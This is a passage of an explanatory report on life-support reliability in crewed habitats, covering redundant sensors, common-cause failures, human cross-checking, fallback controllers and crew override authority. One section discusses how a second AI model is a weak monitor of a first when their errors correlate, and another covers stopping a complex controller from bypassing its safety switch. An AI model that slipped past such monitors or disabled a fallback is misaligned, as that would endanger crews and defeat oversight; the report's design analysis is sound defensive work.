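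With three sensors the software can take a vote. In two-out-of-three voting, the alarm sounds when at least two sensors call for it, so it fails if two or three sensors have failed. If each fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of that is

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The 3 is the number of possible pairs of failed sensors. The result is 0.03 per cent, about 34 times better than one sensor. The next table compares the rules, assuming that each sensor also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of occasions and that all these errors are independent.

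| What sounds the alarm | Real fault missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three, a majority vote, is the only rule here that improves on a single sensor in both columns. *Simulation for goal-based mission continuation on-board interplanetary spacecraft* (Wander and Förstner, 2018) lists majority voting among the techniques that have made deep-space missions possible for decades.

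When three sensors report numbers, software can use the middle one. If the readings are 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0 mmHg, it uses 2.1, so a single faulty sensor does no harm. But if the 6.0 is right and the other two sensors are stuck near 2, they would outvote the only working one, and software that switches off outvoted sensors would remove the crew's only good reading. The display should therefore show all three values, or at least show that they disagree.

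### When one failure in ten has a shared cause

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers often allow for common causes with a beta factor, $\beta$, which is the share of each unit's failures that disable all the units at once. If $\beta$ is 10 per cent, then

$$P \approx \beta p + 3\,[(1-\beta)p]^2 = 0.001 + 0.00024 = 0.00124$$

The voting system now fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, which is four times as often as before but still only an eighth as often as one sensor. Shared causes produce only a tenth of each sensor's failures but about 80 per cent of the voting system's failures.

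Redundancy gets rid of most independent failures but leaves those with a common cause. Common causes can therefore account for a small share of all failures but a much larger share of a redundant system's unavailability. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center who has studied the problem in life support for many years, says in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025) that common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures. O'Connor, in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, cites studies in which they contributed 20 to 80 per cent of the unavailability of nuclear reactor safety systems.

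Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps. With five sensors and a three-out-of-five vote, the probability of failure from independent faults falls below 0.001 per cent, but the total failure probability stays at about 0.10 per cent. Jones concludes that redundancy cannot reduce the failure probability below that of the common cause, and that using more than two or three identical units usually gains little.

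The 10 per cent beta factor is uncertain, and few habitats have run for long enough to measure it. The voting system's reliability depends heavily on this figure. Raising it from 2 to 20 per cent increases how often the system fails from 0.05 to 0.22 per cent of the time. Downer (2009) makes a similar complaint about aviation in *When Failure is an Option*, arguing that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of what it achieves in practice.

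Aircraft engines have also failed together. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java. The next year, as O'Connor recounts, all three engines of Eastern Air Lines flight 855 lost their oil because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off each one the night before. When the gauges showed no oil in any engine, the crew suspected the gauges, since three leaks at once seemed almost impossible, as they would have been if the engines had been independent. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely.

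Software is an easily overlooked common cause of failure. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) describes how spacecraft often use three or four identical processors that run in step and vote on their outputs. The vote protects against a broken processor but not against a programming mistake, because every processor runs the same program and makes the same mistake at the same moment. Similarly, three working carbon dioxide sensors will all give wrong readings if one program converts their signals with the wrong formula.

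### Backups that work on different principles

Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, explains that a spare of the same design cannot fix a design error, because both units share it. The environment can also disable both units. For example, a solar flare that blinds a certain type of optical sensor will also blind a backup of the same type. Hogan recommends design diversity. To determine its orientation, a satellite might fall back on an Earth sensor and a magnetometer, which are less accurate than its usual method but work differently. Hogan wrote for uncrewed satellites near Earth, but the reasoning applies equally to a cabin.

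Jones suggests using components with different technologies and manufacturers, physically separating and shielding them, and avoiding shared control, power or location. For carbon dioxide, an infrared sensor and a colour-changing chemical tube differ in nearly all these ways. If such changes cut the beta factor from 10 to 1 per cent, the voting system in the example would fail about 0.04 per cent of the time.

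Checks with different weaknesses could in theory fail together even less often than independent ones, as *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* found with a mathematical model. Suppose the cabin is humid half the time and dry half the time, and sensor A misses 2 per cent of faults in humid air and none in dry air, for an average of 1 per cent. If sensor B has the same weakness, both miss 0.02 per cent of faults ($0.5 \times 0.02^2$), twice what independence predicts ($0.01^2$). If B is weak only in dry air, they never both miss the same fault. It is therefore better to choose a backup that works well where the main sensor works badly, even if it is no better on average.

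NASA's *Common Cause Failure Modes* warns that even redundant systems built from different hardware can fail from a common cause. For example, an infrared sensor and a chemical tube placed in the same stagnant corner will both accurately measure the air there, which may differ from the air in the rest of the habitat.

### Spares on the way to Mars

The same arithmetic applies to the machines that the sensors monitor, and Jones's conclusions about them have become less optimistic. *Ultra Reliable Closed Loop Life Support for Long Space Missions* (Jones and Ewert, 2010) argued that enough spares could make life support extremely reliable. The spares would weigh about as much as the original system, provided the original was not too unreliable.

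That argument holds only if the spare survives whatever broke the first unit. Jones (2012), in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, distinguishes common event failures from common mode failures. In a common event failure, one outside event hits everything that is running, as when a power surge burns out two pumps. A third pump stored in a locker is unharmed. In a common mode failure, units fail in the same way for the same reason, perhaps months apart, as when a seal slowly dissolves in the fluid it holds. The stored pump has the same seal, so it will fail the same way.

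Jones (2016), in *We Can't Count on Repairing All Failures Going to Mars*, defines a common-cause failure as one that identical units or spare parts cannot cure. New designs tend to have many of these failures early on, caused by errors in requirements, parts or operations. He thinks the failure history of the space station's life support suggests that more are likely, and that they will probably need design changes. The blocked water separator in Luca Parmitano's spacesuit fits the definition, because a new separator running on the same silica-laden water could have clogged too. NASA could send different equipment to the space station, but a crew halfway to Mars would have only what they had packed.

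In a 2015 paper, Jones estimated that common causes of failure typically cancel the benefit of having more than two identical units, and that reliable life support could need three to five diverse systems, which would add a lot of mass. To reduce cost, he suggested that one system that the crew can repair by replacing small components could take the place of two of the diverse systems, though this requires more tools, space and planning.

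Five different systems are hard to test thoroughly, as well as heavy. If new designs fail often until engineers have found their faults, each of the five needs its own testing programme, and on a fixed budget each gets a fifth as much. A better compromise may be one thoroughly tested main system and a simple backup with little in it to get wrong, such as canisters of absorbent and a fan. Jones, in *Design for Reliability (DfR) in Space Life Support*, also counts simplification among the ways to improve reliability.

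### How often to test

The 1 per cent chance of a hidden sensor failure depends on how often somebody tests the sensor. Suppose hidden failures happen at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and a technician tests the sensor every $T$ hours and repairs it if necessary. A failure is about equally likely at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The share of time for which the sensor is dead without anyone knowing, called its average unavailability, is then

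$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A sensor with one hidden failure per 100,000 hours spends about 0.4 per cent of its time in an undetected failed state if it is tested monthly ($T = 730$ hours), and about 4.4 per cent if it is tested yearly ($T = 8{,}760$ hours). It fails at the same rate in both cases, but with yearly tests each failure goes unnoticed for longer. The 1 per cent in the voting example corresponds to a test about every 12 weeks.

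A test is useful only if it exercises the part that might have failed. Sending an electronic test signal to the display leaves the sensor itself untested. Comparing a fixed sensor with a portable meter can also mislead, because a carbon dioxide sensor stuck at 2.0 mmHg will agree with the meter whenever the air is at 2.0 mmHg. An easy check is to breathe on the sensor. Exhaled air contains about 4 per cent carbon dioxide, or 30 mmHg, so the reading should rise within a minute or so. This tests the sensor, software and display together, but detecting a slow drift still requires gas of known composition.

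Staggering the tests also helps. If a technician tests all three sensors on the same day every 12 weeks, a shared failure stays hidden for six weeks on average. Testing a different sensor every four weeks takes the same amount of work and reveals a shared failure after two weeks on average, as long as the technician checks the other two as soon as one turns out to be dead. In the example, this reduces missed faults from 0.12 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. It also gives a technician who does the job wrongly, as the Eastern Air Lines mechanics did, four weeks to discover the mistake before repeating it on another sensor.

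Testing very often eventually does harm, because a sensor under test usually isn't watching the air. If each test takes it out of action for a time $\tau$, the total unavailability is $\lambda T/2 + \tau/T$, which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\lambda}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{0.00001}} \approx 224\ \text{hours}$$

for a 15-minute test, or about every nine days. The sensor is then unavailable 0.22 per cent of the time, compared with 0.40 per cent for monthly tests. The monthly schedule takes less than a third of the crew's time, so it may well be the better choice.

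### What a person adds

Now let a person check the cabin, and suppose they miss one fault in five. By the standards of the sensors this is dreadful. But if their misses are independent of the sensors' failures, the chance that both the vote and the person miss a fault is

$$0.00124 \times 0.2 \approx 0.00025$$

or 0.025 per cent. A person who misses 20 per cent of faults therefore adds far more than two extra sensors that each miss 1 per cent, which only brought the figure down to 0.10.

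If the person looks at the same display, almost all of this benefit disappears. When a shared cause has frozen all three sensors at 2.0 mmHg, the person reads 2.0 from the display. At best they might notice when two dead sensors have outvoted a working one, but those cases account for only 0.024 of the 0.124 per cent. The organisation might still record two checks, one by machine and one by hand, even though both rely on the same sensors.

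People who have their own meter but skip half their readings when the display is green fall between these extremes. They miss 60 per cent of faults (half because they skip the reading, and a fifth of the rest), which leaves 0.07 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the person checks in time. If carbon dioxide removal stops in the four-person cabin, a daily reading has only a one-in-six chance of falling within the four hours before the level reaches 5 mmHg. A daily round is a good way to find slow faults and dead sensors, but for a sudden stoppage the crew have to rely mainly on alarms they know are working.

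### Two people watching the same machine

If each person misses 20% of faults, two people checking independently should together miss only 4%. Experiments suggest that pairs rarely do this well, because people tend to check less when they know someone else is checking, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

In 2016, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, compared people who checked automation alone with people who believed they shared the checking with a partner. The 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant. The automation displayed the state of a reaction chamber, and participants could click on two raw values to see whether it was right. They also had to keep up with mental arithmetic and a valve-operating task. Half worked alone. The other half believed that they had a partner and that only the team's result would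 count. They could not talk to the partner or see the partner's screen.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 displays, while those with a partner each checked an average of 85. Counting a display as checked if either partner had checked it, the pairs covered 125, and the difference from 112 was small enough to be due to chance. If two people had each kept up the solo rate and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137. The pairs were ahead in the first few minutes, but people working alone improved with practice, while those with partners checked slightly less as the session went on. The session lasted only 48 minutes, much less than a watch on a spacecraft.

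That experiment measured effort but not missed faults, because the automation never failed. Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. People who shared the job found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did gain an advantage. Manzey and two colleagues had also found, in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), that people loafed less when they expected individual feedback.

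So the problem is more that nobody can tell who did the work than that two people are useless together. Two older studies that Cymek and colleagues review, one with aircrews, also found that pairs made about as many errors as individuals when using automated aids. Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which assumes that each extra person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

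People also seem to loaf when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot marked 91 of 96 defects correctly. Of the five it missed, people working after it found an average of 3.3 and missed 34 per cent, while people working alone found 4.2 and missed 16 per cent.

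Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of each board and took their time, so the students with the robot were probably paying less attention to what they saw. Several people in the Berlin cabin experiments had likewise opened the right readings without taking them in. The robot was still useful, because together the robot and the person missed fewer than two defects in 96, assuming the person left its correct marks in place. But a designer who predicted the number of missed defects from how well people inspect alone would underestimate it by half.

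Hospitals have tried making double checks independent. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), a randomised trial in a simulator, found that independent double checks helped experienced nurses catch more errors, but not nurses early in their careers. A second checker who can't recognise a wrong dose adds little, even when working independently.

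### Designing the human check

These results favour giving each check to one named person and using anyone else who is available for a check of a different kind. In a closed habitat a reasonable set might look like this:

- A portable instrument with its own battery and a working principle different from the fixed sensors'. Someone calibrates it from a different bottle, ideally from a different supplier, and confirms that it responds to breath before each use. It can also go where there are no sensors, such as a sleeping compartment.
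- A reading written down before the display is seen. Someone who has just seen 2.0 on the wall may read an ambiguous 2.4 as close enough. Writing first also leaves a record of the disagreement, which is harder to explain away a week later.
- A symptom log that each person keeps separately. On the earlier headache estimates, two or more headaches in a crew of four are nearly 50 times as likely at 5 mmHg as at 2, but only if people don't prompt each other. The log is a poor alarm, because at 5 mmHg nobody reports anything about four times in five.
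- Physical inspection. Jones observes that people nearby readily notice serious faults. Someone can hold a strip of tissue to a vent, feel whether a motor is hot, listen to a bearing or look at a filter. None of this depends on the monitor's software or power supply.
- Seeded test faults, which somebody plants to find out whether the checks work.

On an inhabited craft, it is safer to test a check by planting something physical and harmless than by falsifying the live display. A colleague might cover part of a spare vent with card, or hand over a sample bag of gas with a known amount of carbon dioxide. One person, on board or on the ground, should keep the list of what has been planted and cancel the test as soon as any other alarm sounds.

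The results also supply the individual feedback that kept people checking in Cymek's experiment, and a measured miss rate to replace the assumed one in five. A small programme of tests would be enough to reveal a check that never works, but measuring the miss rate takes more. If the crew catch eight planted faults out of ten, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to about 66 to 90 per cent, and planting one fault a week would provide about 50 tests in a year.

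### A second AI model as the checker

A second AI model adds little as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and models do seem to make many of the same mistakes. A tired crew may still want to hand the checking to a second model because it doesn't get bored and takes no crew time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one case, models from two companies with no publicly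 stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

More recent evidence points the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error, a measure of its typical squared size, by

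$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

This measure is 0.33 for three independent forecasters, 0.47 for three with a correlation of 0.2, and 0.85 for the three models. Asking all three models is therefore worth about as much as asking 1.2 independent ones.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about 14 per cent of questions the vote rejected a right answer that at least one model had given.

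None of these tests involved life support. They probably overstate the problem in one respect, because they compare the models' agreement with random picking, even though an exam question often has one tempting wrong answer that attracts people as well as models. A habitat designer needs to know how often the second model would miss an error that the first had made, which agreement on wrong answers measures only indirectly. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this by using models to grade other models. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they shared the mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than themselves.

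Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of an assistant's status reports are wrong. An independent checker that catches four-fifths of these errors would leave 0.4 per cent of reports wrong and undetected. If the checker shares half of the assistant's blind spots and catches four-fifths of the remaining errors, that figure rises to 1.2 per cent. The checker still helps, but a crew who assumed it was independent would underestimate the rate of undetected errors by a factor of three.

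A second model should be a more independent checker if it is given different evidence, such as fan speed, power use and the crew's handwritten readings, and estimates the carbon dioxide level before it sees the first model's conclusion. Choosing a model from another company is probably the least effective way to make the checker independent, because two unrelated models that read the same log, with the same frozen 2.0 mmHg in it, will both report that the air is fine. Ordinary code is usually the better choice where it can do the check, as with the assistant's claim to have opened all 40 equipment logs, because it is unlikely to share a language model's misreadings. Planted faults with known answers are as necessary here as for the crew, because a second model's approval is a poor measure of the first one's accuracy.

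The Colombian result also suggests having a person check when the models disagree, instead of settling the disagreement by a vote. That would be the "any of three" rule from the first table, with the same drawback. Fifteen models would disagree so often that the crew would soon stop checking, so two or three with really different inputs seem a better place to start.

### Crew time, mass and false alarms

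The next table uses the figures above to compare ways of improving the three-sensor system. Each row changes only one thing, and the crew times are rough estimates.

| Change | Faults missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | |
| Two more identical sensors | 0.10% | Mass, power and about 2 hours of testing a year |
| Sensors tested in turn, not together | 0.06% | Almost nothing |
| Sensors of different kinds | 0.04% | Separate spares and more disagreements |
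| A person with an independent meter | 0.025% | About 12 hours a year for a two-minute daily reading |
| A person reading the same display | 0.12% | The same reading time, for almost no benefit |

The 0.025 per cent figure for the person applies only to faults slow enough for a daily reading to catch. Even so, the change in the table that needs the fewest resources does more than the one most engineers would think of first. The daily reading takes only twelve hours a year, but a habitat has many things to check besides carbon dioxide. Twenty such readings a day would take 40 minutes, and a crew with that much routine checking might start filling in numbers from memory.

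Diversity adds the most mass in large equipment. Three different pumps need three sets of spare seals, while three identical pumps can share one set, and the crew can strip one pump to repair another. Sensors weigh little, so it makes sense to diversify them first and to accept identical pumps monitored by different types of sensors.

False alarms limit how many different checks a habitat can use. Sensors that work on different principles drift in different ways, so they will disagree more often than identical ones even when nothing is wrong. A portable meter that gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of readings will produce about four a year if used once a day. That is tolerable if the crew can resolve each one in a few minutes with a chemical tube. Before adding any check, the designers should work out how many disagreements a habitat with no faults will produce in a month.

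## What should happen when the system cannot trust its own readings?

A habitat's independent checks will sometimes disagree, and the crew may need an hour or more to find out which reading is wrong. Until then, the correct status of the air is "unknown". A light that can only be green or red cannot show this, so the software has to show a missing or doubtful reading as green, which hides the problem, or as red, which adds another false alarm.

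### The "unknown" state

A third state, perhaps a grey light, avoids this choice, provided that the designers specify when it comes on. For a carbon dioxide display, it could come on when:

- no new reading has arrived within a set time
- the reading has stayed exactly the same for an hour, as a stuck sensor's would
- two sensors differ by more than their normal errors
- the value sits at the end of the instrument's scale
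- the sensor's routine test is overdue
- a learned model has received inputs outside the range of its training data

Three acoustic sensors on the Titan submersible registered nothing, which looked the same as sensor readings from a quiet hull. A display that showed "zero" only for recently tested sensors would have greyed out those three channels.

The system should also show the age and source of every number. "2.0 mmHg" could mean that a wall sensor measured 2.0 forty seconds ago, or that it did so last night and then stopped transmitting. It could also mean that the sensor has failed and software is estimating the value from past behaviour. Only the forty-second-old reading is good evidence about the air now.

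A reading goes out of date faster in a small space. If removal stopped just after the last measurement, the level in the four-person cabin would rise by 0.72 mmHg an hour. To keep the displayed value within 0.2 mmHg of the actual level, the display should turn grey after 0.2 ÷ 0.72 = 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes. In the 5-cubic-metre submersible, it should turn grey after 50 seconds.

Many displays combine several readings into one light. The combined light should be red if any input is red, grey if none is red but at least one is unknown, and green only if every input is good. If each of 20 inputs is unknown 1 per cent of the time, the light would be grey about 18 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$), and the crew would soon ignore it. More reliable sensors are the best remedy, but giving each system its own light and naming the doubtful reading beside it also help. If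 a language model writes the status report, ordinary code should put the unknown readings at the top, because models often leave out readings already marked as abnormal in their input.

A grey light is useful only if it comes with a task and a deadline. The task is usually to take a reading with a portable meter, and the deadline depends on how long the crew would need to restore carbon dioxide removal if it had stopped.

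### Handing over to a simpler controller

An uncrewed spacecraft can often respond to a surprise by doing almost nothing. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, a mid-2000s paper by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, describes how a conventional craft abandons its planned commands when conditions differ from those its operators expected, then stays nearly inactive until new commands arrive from Earth. A crewed habitat has to keep cleaning its air, so it needs a simpler mode of operation to fall back on.

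Suppose a complex controller, perhaps a learned one, balances carbon dioxide removal against power use. A simple monitor checks every few minutes whether the cabin is still in a state from which a fallback controller could keep people safe. If it isn't, or if the monitor has no reliable reading, a switch replaces the complex controller with the fallback, which might do no more than blow air at full speed through a canister of absorbent. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes this arrangement, called Simplex.

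Its main attraction is that engineers no longer have to prove that the complex controller is always right. Freed and colleagues explain why such a proof is difficult. The software's decisions are hard to inspect, the range of possible test scenarios is enormous, and a long record of use, probably the best source of trust, doesn't exist for a new system. With a fallback in place, each part needs a different proof:

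- The complex controller may make poor decisions, but designers must show that it cannot bypass the switch, damage the fallback's equipment or use up its power and absorbent.
- The monitor must trigger early enough from every state the cabin can reach. It needs its own sensors, power and processor, and if it fails, its failure should cause a handover.
- The switch may sit unused for a year and must then work, so the crew have to test it on a schedule.
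- The fallback must bring the cabin back within limits from any state in which the monitor might hand over. It must also keep it there until the crew can repair the fault or leave.

The proof that the fallback is safe can be short. If the normal removal unit holds the cabin at 2 mmHg, a fallback with half its capacity would let the level settle at 4 mmHg, and one with a third at 6 mmHg. To stay below a limit of 5 mmHg, the fallback needs 40 per cent of the normal capacity plus some margin.

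The proof about the complex controller is easier to get wrong, because a controller can take harmful actions as well as stop working. Some removal units capture carbon dioxide in a bed of material and then heat the bed to drive the gas overboard. If the controller opened the wrong valve during heating, a bed holding half a kilogram of carbon dioxide would raise the gas's partial pressure in the cabin by about 2.1 mmHg almost at once. A mechanical interlock that prevents this valve position is easier to verify than a learned program that is supposed never to choose it.

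The controller can also stop responding. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tested an autonomous control program in 1999, after managers had reduced the program's role from controlling the whole mission to partial control during two non-critical weeks. Freed and colleagues report that part of the program deadlocked in flight, meaning that parts of the software were waiting for each other and none could continue. Before launch, ordinary testing had missed several errors of the same type in another part of the program, but automated analysis found them. The complex controller should therefore send a signal to a monitor every few seconds, and the monitor should hand over control if the signals stop.

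None of these proofs helps if the monitor reads the same stuck sensor as the complex controller, because it will then never hand over.

### The latest moment to hand over

In the four-person cabin, take 5 mmHg as the limit and suppose that restoring removal takes 1.5 hours. The crew may have to fetch a canister, connect it and confirm that air is flowing through it. With limit $L$, rate of rise $r$ and restoring time $t_r$, the highest level at which handover can begin is

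$$p_{\text{handover}} = L - r\,t_r = 5 - 0.72 \times 1.5 \approx 3.9\ \text{mmHg}$$

This leaves no margin for delay or error. If the monitor checks every ten minutes, the level could rise another 0.12 mmHg between checks. If its sensor could also read 0.2 mmHg low, the trigger has to drop by both amounts, to about 3.6 mmHg.

When the sensor itself is in doubt, a clock has to replace it. If the last trusted reading was $p_0$ = 2 mmHg and removal may have stopped immediately afterwards, the time left to begin is

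$$t = \frac{L - p_0}{r} - t_r = \frac{5 - 2}{0.72} - 1.5 \approx 2.7\ \text{hours}$$

The countdown starts at the last trusted reading, not when the light turns grey. If the software takes an hour to recognise that a sensor has stuck, the crew have 1.7 hours left. A good reading from a portable meter restarts the countdown.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Latest level for handover | Time to act after a trusted 2 mmHg |
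|---|---|---|
| Four people, 100 cubic metres | 3.9 mmHg | 2.7 hours |
| Six people | 3.4 mmHg | 1.3 hours |
| Restoring removal takes 3 hours | 2.8 mmHg | 1.2 hours |
| Four people, 50 cubic metres | 2.8 mmHg | 35 minutes |
| Four people, 5 cubic metres | None | None |

Two visitors cut the time by half, so the monitor needs an accurate headcount. In a small submersible (last row), no reading is early enough, because the level would rise by more than 21 mmHg during the 1.5 hours the crew would take to restore removal. The submersible's backup therefore has to start within minutes or run all the time.

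Switching to the fallback loop can itself cause problems. While the loop is on standby, its output has no effect on the cabin, so its integral term, which accumulates the gap between the reading and the target, can keep growing for days. At handover, that term would drive the fan or valve to one extreme. Engineers prevent this by making the standby loop follow the active controller's output until the switch.

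Control also shouldn't return to the complex controller automatically once the air improves. If that controller is faulty, it would push the level up again, the monitor would switch back to the fallback, and the cycle would repeat. The fallback should stay in control until a person has found the cause.

A fallback can work as designed and still leave the crew in difficulty if nobody has fully prepared for what happens afterwards. NASA (2023), in its technical requirements for human-rating, describes how a system failure put the Soyuz capsule returning the space station's Expedition 6 crew into its backup mode, a steeper ballistic descent without active steering. The capsule landed short of the planned zone. The crew survived but had to fend for themselves while they waited, because the capsule had no means of giving rescuers an accurate location. Engineers then added a locator, which helped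 when another Soyuz descended in the same way at the end of Expedition 15.

### Steps of retreat

If the fallback also fails, the crew need somewhere else to retreat to. Each step depends on supplies and on skills that fade without practice.

| Step | Supplies | Skill to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback control | Absorbent, a separate fan and its own power | Confirming that removal has restarted |
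| Manual operation | Portable meter, canisters, a printed timetable | Running fans and changing canisters by the clock |
| Isolating a module | Air supply and removal on the side where people stay | Counting people, clearing the hatchway, sealing it |
| Breathing masks | Bottled oxygen, or a filter for the right gas | Putting on the right mask quickly |
| Refuge | Separate air, power and water, and a place for everyone | Powering up the refuge and, for a capsule, flying it home |

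The absorbent is heavy. Lithium hydroxide, long used in spacecraft, can absorb at most about 0.92 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram. Four people produce 4.16 kg of carbon dioxide a day, so they need at least 4.5 kg of lithium hydroxide daily, or 45 kg for a ten-day repair.

A crew can operate the system manually without relying on the doubtful sensor. A canister with 3 kg of lithium hydroxide lasts four people about 16 hours at best, so changing it every 12 hours leaves a reasonable margin without measuring anything. The crew still need a way to notice mistakes. NASA notes that a crew can't fly a spacecraft by hand safely or accurately without displays, instruments or windows, and the same is true of controlling the air by hand.

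Closing a hatch protects people from a leak or toxic gas, but it also leaves them with less air. If the four retreat into half the cabin, carbon dioxide rises twice as fast, and the time they have to restore its removal falls from 2.7 hours to 35 minutes. Before sealing the hatch, they should make sure that a working removal unit is on their side.

A mask lasts minutes or hours, depending on how hard the wearer works. A person breathes roughly 8 litres a minute at rest and may breathe 40 when working hard, so a bottle that supplies 600 litres to a simple open mask lasts about 75 minutes at rest and 15 during hard work. An open mask also releases unused oxygen into the cabin, which increases the risk of fire. A filter mask doesn't rely on a bottle, but it supplies no oxygen, so it is useless in a cabin that is short of oxygen. The crew have to practise choosing the right mask as well as putting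 it on. NASA requires that the crew can reach emergency equipment without tools in the time the hazard allows.

Carbon dioxide builds up in a refuge as it does in a sealed module, but faster. If the removal unit was off, five people in a capsule that holds 10 cubic metres of air would raise carbon dioxide by about 9 mmHg an hour, from 2 to 5 mmHg in 20 minutes. Somebody therefore has to start the unit before the hatch closes. The capsule also needs regular inspection, as the cracked window of Shenzhou-20 showed.

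The crew shouldn't always take the steps in this order. If there is toxic gas, they should put on masks immediately, and a fast leak may leave time only to reach the capsule. For slower faults, each step has to begin early enough to leave time for the next one. If the attempt to restore removal might fail, and moving to the refuge takes another half hour, the crew should start the attempt by 3.6 mmHg ($5 - 0.72 \times 2$) instead of 3.9, before adding any margin for sensor error.

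### Who may override whom

Whether software should act without asking often depends on how quickly the fault does harm and how easily someone can undo the response. Software can start a spare carbon dioxide unit without asking, because an unnecessary start only uses some power and adds some wear. It should normally ask before sealing a hatch, since someone may be on the wrong side.

The case for automatic action is strongest when the crew may be unable to act. Within minutes of the first alarm, the pilots of Helios flight 522 were probably incapable of correcting their mistake. Some light aircraft now have a system that lands them if the pilot stops responding. NASA's software handbook applies the same reasoning to spacecraft: functions that keep the crew alive should not depend on communication with Earth or on crew intervention, and designers should consider the possibility that the crew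 is absent or incapacitated.

NASA's human-rating requirements also include automatic escape during launch. If the spacecraft detects that its rocket is about to fail catastrophically, it must start the abort itself, because a person would be too slow. The crew and mission control must also be able to start an abort, since they probably have more information than the automatic system.

A person who overrides automation can also turn a manageable fault into a disaster. At Three Mile Island, the emergency water was running as designed until the operators cut it back. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes an aircraft incident in which pilots pulled on the controls while the autopilot was still connected. The aircraft pitched violently, at 2.3 times the force of gravity, and then oscillated, injuring four people in the cabin. Pilots learn that only one pilot, human or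 automatic, should fly at a time, but in every case that researchers and the NTSB studied, pilots had tried to overpower the autopilot by hand. The NTSB asked for certification standards that would prevent such upsets.

Taking manual control of a valve should disconnect the software from it, and the display should show whether the crew or the software has control. Otherwise a crew member may open the valve slightly while the software, responding to a bad sensor, closes it further.

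NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, even when some other part has already failed. The combination matters because people are more likely to press the wrong button while they are dealing with a failure. A common protection is to require two commands, "arm" and then "execute", for anything hazardous. Hogan notes that software can also block a series of inappropriate commands, but this makes it more complex and more intrusive. He advises agreeing early in the design how much authority the software will have over ground controllers.

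Blocking commands is riskier when the software's readings are in doubt. If a carbon dioxide sensor is stuck at 2.0 mmHg, the software might reject a correct order to start emergency removal because the reading makes it appear unnecessary. For most life-support commands, delaying and requesting confirmation is safer than refusing.

A time limit can protect against both an impaired crew and a faulty monitor. In the four-person cabin, an alarm could sound at 3.0 mmHg and the fallback start at 3.3 unless someone cancelled it, giving the crew about 25 minutes to respond. A cancellation would last 20 minutes, and a second one would require a new reading from the portable meter, so a crew with good evidence could keep the fallback off, but a confused or unconscious crew could not do so for long. Even after one mistaken cancellation, the level would be only about 3.5 mmHg.

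Commands from Earth need an age limit as well. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a command arrives at least 44 minutes after the habitat sent the data it is based on. Carbon dioxide could have risen by 0.5 mmHg in the meantime. A command such as "stay on the main unit" should include a condition, for example that carbon dioxide in the cabin is still below 3 mmHg.

### What astronauts want

Astronauts seem to strongly favour human control. For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) invited 123 people at NASA to complete an online survey in June and July 2025. Seventy-three worked in the astronaut office and 50 in the office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven began the survey and 25 finished it. Seventeen of the 27 were analog astronauts, and eight had flown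 in space.

Nearly all participants wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times, and none preferred fully autonomous AI. Across the four scenarios, the most popular role for AI was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, though the preferred level of autonomy varied. One scenario resembled the cabin example, with a failed carbon dioxide scrubber, a working backup, and AI available for troubleshooting. Another involved a hole in the hull.

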